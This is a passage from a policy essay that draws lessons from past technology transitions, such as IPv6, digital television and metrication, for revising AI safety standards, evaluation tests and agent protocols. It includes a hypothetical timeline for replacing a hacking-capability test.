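By contrast, US agencies repeatedly missed federal IPv6 deadlines and faced no real penalty. Belgium and Singapore went further and required private companies to support IPv6, but Thaler judged in 2017 that few such government measures had been valuable enough to drive significant adoption.

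A mandate also needs something for people to switch to. When Congress set the date for the television switch in 2006, no shop sold a converter box at the expected price of about $50. NTIA wrote a technical standard for one, with advice from broadcasters and manufacturers. Manufacturers had barely 12 months to bring boxes to market, compared with a typical 18. The agency certified the first box in September 2007 but waited to mail coupons until boxes reached shops in February 2008, because each coupon expired after 90 days.

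The EU's AI Act also set dates before the necessary standards existed, and legislators had to postpone those dates. Engineers already knew how to convert a digital signal for an analogue television, whereas the AI committee also faced questions about fairness. A deadline can speed up engineering, but it is less likely to help a committee settle a disagreement about values or design a test that nobody yet knows how to write.

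### Does compatibility work?

Compatibility made it possible to start adopting TLS 1.3, which spread only after engineers made it look like its predecessor. Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), which lets routers signal congestion before they have to discard data, had a similar recovery. In the early 2000s, it crashed some home routers, and firewalls began to block it.

The makers of Linux and Windows servers then set them to use ECN when another computer requested it but not to request it themselves. This carried almost no risk, and support among the top million websites rose from near zero in 2008 to 65 per cent in late 2014. ECN was still little used, because most computers did not request it by default. MCP has a similar gap between support and use, since its official TypeScript client still opens with the old method by default.

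IPv4 and IPv6, by contrast, have run side by side for decades. Thaler points out that a long overlap gives people time to install more of the old technology, which makes the eventual change harder. Intermediaries can also make the change harder. APNIC explains that companies such as Cloudflare can serve a website to IPv6 users even if the site's own servers support only IPv4. This helps visitors but gives the website's owner less reason to upgrade.

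Metric campaigners make the same complaint about labels with both metric and imperial units. The UK Metric Association (UKMA) says Australia's Board found that such labels slowed learning and restricted them to cases where people needed them. UKMA's *comparison with australia* says Britain allowed them for very long periods and few people bothered to change. The Metric Maven's *Australian Metrication & American Procrastination* (2013), a pro-metric blog post, goes further and claims that direct conversion takes about a year and that dual units can delay it for decades. Britain also abandoned compulsory conversion in some trades, so its experience doesn't show how much the labels mattered.

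Converter boxes avoided this problem because they kept old televisions working after analogue broadcasts ended. But dual labels and dual-stack networks keep the old standard in use. A designer who wants a transition to finish should therefore prefer compatibility that keeps people's equipment working while allowing the old standard to end.

Some transitions do not need to finish. The designers of HTTP/2, a faster version of the protocol that carries web pages, never intended it to eliminate the previous version. A long overlap is more serious when the old standard is insecure, as SSL 3.0 was.

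### Does paying for old equipment work?

The television coupons are again the supporting example. NTIA approved requests for 64.1 million coupons, and households used almost 35 million, worth about $1.4 billion. The programme created a market for a product that had not existed and helped many people who would otherwise have lost their only television service. But the coupons came with a fixed date for ending analogue broadcasts, so nobody can tell how many households would have bought a box for $40 less if those broadcasts had continued.

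Payments without an effective deadline have a weaker record. South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives for IPv6, and Thaler lists these among the measures that mostly did too little. Even when a tax break covers a company's costs, it cannot make other networks support the new protocol.

Transitions can also finish without much compensation. New Zealand met its metric target without financial assistance, and browser makers paid no one to replace SHA-1 certificates. The US metric study recommended that costs should "lie where they fall".

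Payment and compulsion are also hard to separate politically. In a speech quoted in The Metric Maven's *The Metric Hearings of 1975* (2013), US senator Claiborne Pell said that disputes over both had defeated earlier metric bills. He argued that people in hardship had a much stronger case for compensation if the government forced them to convert. On this view, payments make a mandate fairer and easier to pass, even if they would not complete a transition alone.

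### Changes that one party can make alone

The more each party relies on what others do, the more a transition needs a common date. A driver cannot safely change sides of the road before everyone else, but a household can install address sharing without telling anyone. AI standards fall at different points between these extremes.

Moving to a new version of an agent protocol is partly an individual decision and partly a joint one. Each developer can add support for the new version alone, but removing the old one in practice requires coordinating with others, as some MCP server operators found when clients could no longer connect.

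Whether a transition between evaluation protocols finishes or stalls depends on who uses the scores. METR could replace its test suite whenever it wanted because it controlled the tasks and published the results. If a law or several companies' safety frameworks relied on those scores, they would all need to adopt the new test and a converted threshold together. Converting the threshold would be the difficult part. Thaler observes that people can often translate easily between two formats, but almost never between two meanings. A tester can easily put old results into a new file format, but may be unable to establish what score on the new test is equivalent to ten hours on the old one.

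A company can add an AI safeguard without waiting for its competitors, and its product will still work with theirs. But it bears the cost alone and may lose customers. Companies may therefore need a common adoption date for commercial reasons, even when they have no technical need for one.

A company can remove a safeguard without anyone else's cooperation and may save money immediately. Address sharing spread partly for the same reasons. Without outside pressure, safety requirements may therefore be easier to loosen than to tighten. This is an inference, and customers, insurers and a company's own staff can also punish a weakening. Zhu's study of safety frameworks found many weakened or removed commitments, but also many added ones.

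### Limits of the comparison

Nine transitions are too few to separate the effects of five features, and adding one or two cases could change the pattern. Several features also tend to occur together, since a government that sets a firm date is more likely to fund preparation and check progress.

These cases are also unusually well documented. Governments and large companies left audits, official histories and measurements, whereas a small industry that changed its standard without trouble may have left almost no record. Thaler and Aboba also used a selective sample, choosing cases they considered "sufficient to justify the conclusions", which is a good way to illustrate an argument but a poor test of it. Some sources have a stake in their findings, since NTIA was assessing its own programme and the metric groups campaign for conversion.

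Overall adoption figures can be a misleading measure of progress. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that more than half of the website hosts in one survey now support IPv6, but much of that total depends on a few large hosting and cloud companies. A high figure may reflect a handful of decisions and be a poor guide to how hard the change will be for everyone else.

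Completing a transition doesn't necessarily make it a success. The QWERTY dispute shows that people may keep an old standard because replacing it would cost more than the change is worth, and nobody has established whether full metric conversion would have paid for itself in the United States. A finished transition can also leave some people worse off. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FCC listed 401 television stations whose digital signals it expected to miss at least 2 per cent of the people their analogue signals had reached.

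The AI cases are too recent to judge with confidence. Thaler and Aboba suggest waiting five to ten years before deciding that an average protocol has failed, and the new version of MCP was only four months old when researchers last counted MCP servers.

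## How to design AI standards that can be revised

A procedure that makes a standard easy to improve also makes it easy to weaken. If a regulator can replace an outdated safety test in three months, it can replace a demanding test with a lenient one just as quickly. AI standards will need frequent revision, so their designers have to decide in advance who may change them, on what evidence and how fast.

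### How rarely regulators plan for revision

Governments often promise to review their rules, but few do it systematically. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched US regulation for planned adaptation, which they defined as programmes that commit in advance to re-examining a rule and gather new evidence for that purpose.

The researchers collected 32 initiatives, most of them in environmental, health and safety regulation. They excluded over half because they could not confirm that the initiative had gone ahead and substantially changed existing rules. Six of those excluded were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some other agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, or gathered evidence without using it to change rules. Only five programmes qualified, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition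 and animal nutrition. The search was informal, so five in 32 is not a precise rate, but it suggests that a promise to review rules is weak evidence that the review will happen.

The air pollution programme is the most developed. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. Outside scientists check the agency's summary of the evidence before policy officials decide whether to change a standard. The EPA has often missed the schedule and began several reviews only after lawsuits, but it has tightened some standards and relaxed others. As studies linked smaller particles to illness, it also changed its soot and dust standards from measuring all particles in the air to measuring those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later 2.5.

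In aviation, safety reviews start after accidents rather than on set dates. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aviation accidents and recommends changes, and a separate agency decides whether to adopt them. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10 airliners and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice.

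All five programmes kept the people who assessed the evidence apart from those who decided on the rule. Agencies did not set up these arrangements by choice. Officials worried that a rule that might soon change would be harder to enforce, that changing course would look weak, and that reviews would use up money needed for new rules. The worry about money was realistic. Scientists updated the human nutrition standards about every five years until their core funding ended in 1995, and then had to find sponsors for each review. An AI law should therefore require reviews and fund them in advance, rather than rely on the goodwill of whoever wrote the standard.

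### Choices to make before the first version

A standard should state its safety goal separately from the test that checks it. For example, the goal might be that nobody can use a released model to carry out a serious cyberattack, and the test might be a particular set of hacking tasks. Testers can then replace the tasks without reopening the argument about how much protection the public should have, much as the EPA did when it changed its measure of soot. But a goal alone gives companies little guidance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, points out that detailed requirements have to change as fast as the technology. Requirements that refer only to "best practices" last longer but give auditors little to check.

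The writers also need to record why they chose a threshold. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies' safety frameworks with international risk management standards and found that the frameworks often omitted this reasoning. Without it, whoever replaces the test cannot tell what level of risk the new threshold should preserve.

Each version of a standard should have a date, and old versions should stay public. A version of a test must specify the software, tools, number of attempts and scoring rules as well as the tasks, since METR found that changing the software alone could lower a model's score. The main drawback is the work needed to keep old tests running.

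Legislators then have to decide whether the law should refer to one dated version of a standard or to whichever version is current. US federal agencies must cite a specific version. Updating it may require a full round of public notice and comment, according to ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Some agencies declare a better new edition equivalent to the old one so that they don't penalise companies for following the new one. ACUS also proposed that Congress let people petition for an update by listing the changes and their costs and benefits. The agency could then approve the update after taking public comments, without the rest of the usual procedure.

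| What the law cites | What happens when a new version appears | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One dated version | Nothing, until the regulator acts | Companies keep using an outdated test |
| The current version | It applies at once | A private committee can weaken the law |
| One dated version, with a fast approval route | The regulator has, say, 60 days to accept or refuse it | The regulator approves it without proper study |

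Changes to a test can go through a fast approval procedure, but changes to the goal or the level of risk behind a threshold should go through the slower one, because they alter how much protection the law gives.

Reviews should take place on fixed dates and after events such as a serious incident or a leak of test questions. The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021) argues that reviews should be more frequent where knowledge changes quickly, and that some rules do not justify the cost of regular review. ISO reviews its standards every five years. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, changes every quarter, according to Trout and colleagues (Trout works for the company that maintains it). A yearly review may be enough for a safety goal, but tests may need more frequent review, since METR's second test suite was nearly saturated within weeks of its release.

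The law also has to settle what happens if a review is late. The US Department of Energy must review its efficiency standards for appliances and equipment every six years. In 2021 it reported 33 overdue rulemakings, 25 of which had missed the six-year deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026). The 33 amounted to about half of the department's standards. If rules expired whenever a review was late, opponents of a rule would gain from delaying its review. It is safer to keep the old rule in force and let outsiders sue the regulator.

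Old and new versions of a standard should overlap for a fixed period. If companies can choose which test to take, they will choose the easier one. Requiring both tests prevents this and produces more data for comparing them, but roughly doubles the cost of testing.

An emergency route lets the regulator act before the normal procedure finishes. It should require specific evidence of danger, as MCP does for its shorter removal period, and any change made this way should lapse after a set time unless the normal procedure confirms it. Even so, a rushed change can disrupt hospitals and other organisations that update slowly.

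Every revision should come with a complete list of changes that marks each one as stricter or looser. Zhu found that 64 per cent of material changes were not clear from companies' own accounts, so a general summary is not enough. Compiling the list takes time, and people will disagree about some of the labels.

Governments may also need to fund help for people who depend on old systems and gain nothing from the change. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US workplace safety agency pauses enforcement while it helps organisations comply. The paper recommends a similar office for AI, and funding to help people obtain standards. This help should end when the old version does, or recipients will have a reason to delay switching.

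These choices apply differently to each kind of AI standard.

| | Safety requirements | Evaluation protocols | Agent protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should change least | The level of protection | A small set of tasks for tracking progress | The method of agreeing on a version |
| When to review | Yearly and after serious incidents | Every few months, and when scores near a threshold or questions leak | On a regular release schedule and after attacks |
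| How long to overlap | Briefly, since a company can add a safeguard alone | Until testers have linked the results | Until most other software can connect the new way |
| Main legacy cost | New controls and staff training | Retesting released models | Rewriting clients and servers |
| Main danger in a revision | Hidden weakening | A threshold that no longer means the same thing | Broken connections |

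### A worked example: replacing a test of hacking ability

In a hypothetical example, a law requires strong safeguards on any model that could carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. The regulator uses a test of 100 hacking tasks, and any model that passes at least 80 must have the safeguards. Because this threshold is near the top of the scale, a few faulty or leaked tasks could decide the result. The rules therefore require the test to be replaced as soon as any model passes 70 tasks.

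On 14 January 2028 a model scores 72. Leading models have been gaining about two points a month, so one should reach 80 in mid-May.

| Date | Step | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2028 | Report the score of 72, which triggers the replacement | Testing body |
| 31 March | Finish a harder test, using a reserve of tasks that the regulator paid for in 2027 | Testing body |
| 10 April | Publish the choice of models and the conversion method before any model takes the new test | Independent institute |
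| 15 April to 31 May | Run 14 models on both tests | Independent institute |
| 15 June to 15 July | Take public comments on the proposed threshold and the list of changes | Regulator |
| 1 August | Certify that the new threshold is no looser, then approve it | Outside panel, then regulator |
| 1 September to 30 November | Run both tests on every new model and add safeguards if it reaches either threshold | Developers |
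| 1 December | End the old test | Regulator |
| 28 February 2029 | Finish retesting released models that were near the old threshold | Developers |

The linking study needs models close to the threshold, so developers lend the institute five they have not yet released. Four of the 14 results follow.

| Old test | New test |
|---|---|
| 66% | 22% |
| 72% | 29% |
| 77% | 36% |
| 83% | 44% |

An old score of 80 is halfway between 77 and 83, so the matching new score is about 40. Using all 14 models, the institute estimates that the true match lies between 37 and 43. The regulator chooses 37 because a higher threshold might exempt models that the old threshold would have covered. A few models will need safeguards that the old threshold would not have required, and their developers can object during the comment period.

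The institute also checks the threshold against the law's goal by having the models attack copies of real company networks. Models that score 37 or more on the new test break into most of the networks, while those below 30 break into none. Without this check, the conversion would carry over any mistake in the original threshold.

Released models that already have safeguards keep them. A model that scored below 65 on the old test keeps its approval without a retest. Six models without safeguards scored between 65 and 79, so their developers must run the new test. One of them scored 78 on the old test and 39 on the new one, and its developer has 90 days to add safeguards or withdraw the model.

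This treatment resembles adaptive licensing, a proposal for medicines that *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes. A regulator would approve a drug early for a limited group of patients, monitor the results and adjust the licence. The comparison fails for a model that anyone can download, because its developer cannot recall the copies. An AI regulator could set a lower threshold, such as 30, for these models before their release.

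The new threshold takes effect seven and a half months after the trigger. By then leading models would score about 87 on the old test, so starting much later would not have been safe. If someone leaked the old tasks in June, the regulator could use the emergency route to apply the new test immediately, with a provisional threshold of 37 that would expire after 90 days.

### Making a standard harder to loosen than to tighten

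One way to protect a standard from weakening is to let its managers tighten it quickly but require an outside review before they loosen it. Companies have good reason to complain about a requirement that is too strict, but one that is too weak may go unnoticed until someone is harmed.

Under US law, the Department of Energy may make an appliance efficiency standard stricter but may not relax it. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can't Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) argues that this rule encourages manufacturers to find cheaper ways to comply, since they cannot lobby the department for a weaker standard.

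Such a rule could lock in mistakes. In 2016 the department estimated that the strictest option for industrial pumps would save 0.38 quadrillion British thermal units of energy over 30 years, but in 2021 it cut the estimate to 0.25 quadrillion. According to the Utah Attorney General, a federal appeals court also faulted the department for not adequately considering evidence that its standards were making Americans use more energy and water. The court ruled on the department's reasoning and did not measure the effect. An AI rule could fail similarly if it required a filter that blocked legitimate medical questions but did not stop attackers.

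The ban on loosening has not protected every appliance standard either. Congress revoked three recent revisions in 2025, and the department announced plans that year to cut back or remove many others, arguing that the ban protects only the levels written into the statute. In February 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the department revoke standards. When a law provides no ordinary way to correct a mistake, people who object to one standard have more reason to attack the whole system.

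Fast tightening can cause trouble too. The same law lets the department issue a rule without prior public comment if a representative group of interested parties recommends it. The department must then take comments for at least 110 days and withdraw the rule if the comments give good reason to. It used this route for stoves in February 2024, after dropping an earlier proposal that had drawn many objections. Several states challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court ruled in their favour in August 2026. In *State of Mississippi v. Department of Energy*, Judge Oldham (2026) was openly hostile to the department's appliance policy. But he also described how agencies had traditionally avoided lawsuits over such rules by using them only for uncontroversial changes and withdrawing them if anyone objected.

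An AI law could allow requirements to be loosened, but more slowly than they are tightened. For example, a regulator could tighten a test within 30 days, but the change would lapse after six months unless the regulator confirmed it after public comment. Anyone could propose loosening a requirement by publishing evidence that it was mistaken or useless, and a panel independent of the regulator and developers would have 90 days to report. The panel would also review each requirement every two years and recommend removing those with no evident benefit. The EPA's reviews of its air standards offer some support for this approach, since they have led to both tighter and looser standards.

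Someone still has to decide which changes count as loosening. A new test may be stricter for one model and more lenient for another. Zhu treated every mixed change as a loosening. This makes it harder to hide a weakening among improvements, but it also slows useful updates. In the hacking example, the panel needed only about two weeks because the institute had already published its comparison.

### Who should write standards for the newest AI systems

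In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi argue for dividing standards work between slow and fast organisations. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, focusing on fairness in language models. Because an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write, formal bodies would cover settled matters, such as how a company manages risk. AI safety institutes and industry groups would write detailed methods for newer problems, such as how to test the latest models.

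Roberts and Ziosi considered letting newer organisations replace the formal standards bodies, as happened with internet standards. But companies needed common internet protocols to make their products work together, and they gain less from a safety standard that mainly protects other people. Formal bodies have ties to governments and certifiers, which can press companies to adopt one. Roberts and Ziosi also doubted that speeding up the formal bodies would work, because it would weaken their consensus procedures and still leave them too slow.

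Electrical safety provides a precedent for the division of labour. Trout and colleagues recount that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with electrical fires. A century later, the organisation studied a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit. It published a standard in 1996, and the US electrical code began requiring the device in 1999. The private body worked out the technical details before the requirement became general, though a three-year gap would be long in AI.

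Dividing the work also has risks. Companies may choose whichever organisation has the weakest rules, and some interviewees already felt overwhelmed by overlapping documents. The newest dangers would also be handled by organisations with less established safeguards against industry influence. Roberts and Ziosi caution that their findings on fairness may not apply to every area of AI.

Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* that voluntary standards, written by industry together with outside groups, should be the main way of governing AI. Governments would enforce companies' promises and intervene where the market failed. They call this a second-best system, but better than the realistic alternatives. People close to the technology learn of changes sooner than regulators do, and competing standards let users find out which works best.

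They acknowledge that companies may ignore a voluntary standard that costs money, or favour the organisation with the weakest one. They respond that companies also face negligence lawsuits and the threat of regulation. That threat is credible only if the government can write and enforce rules itself, so private standards cannot fully replace public expertise. Private organisations can also be slow. CEN and CENELEC, for example, missed two deadlines for AI standards.

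Mueller and Yoo also warn against standardising too early, because an untested safety standard may create only an illusion of safety. But waiting for proof that a standard works can expose the public to avoidable harm. A reasonable compromise is to let a specialist organisation write and update the tests, while a public authority sets the level of protection and approves each new version. The authority can then adopt a provisional test early and replace it when a better one is ready.

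### Investment, industry influence and repeated compliance work

Companies may hesitate to invest if the rules keep changing. McCray and colleagues suggest that firms may prefer a poor rule to one that disrupts their plans. Announcing changes in advance reduces the problem. In the hacking example, developers know in January that a new test is coming and that it should preserve the existing level of protection. They cannot know how their next model will score, but keeping the old test would only hide that uncertainty.

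Large companies can more easily keep up with frequent revisions. One expert told Roberts and Ziosi that some well-paid industry specialists spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Companies can also place staff on several national committees, each of which has a vote at ISO. A large firm may use this influence to make a standard stricter if the cost would hurt smaller rivals. Restrictions on loosening standards therefore only partly protect against large firms' influence.

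Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring agreement within each category of participant. Under ordinary consensus rules, if civil society members made up only 15 per cent of a committee, it could approve a standard over the objections of most of them. Requiring separate agreement would prevent that, but it would also let each category block decisions, so it makes more sense for goals and thresholds than for routine replacement of test tasks. Grants for independent experts and a public record of who proposed each change would also help.

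Regulators can limit compliance work by grouping minor changes into one yearly edition and requiring new evidence only for the parts that changed. They can also exempt models clearly below a threshold, as in the hacking example, and run the tests themselves for small developers. Leading developers will still have to test often, but much of that testing is of new models, which they would have to test even if the standard stayed the same.
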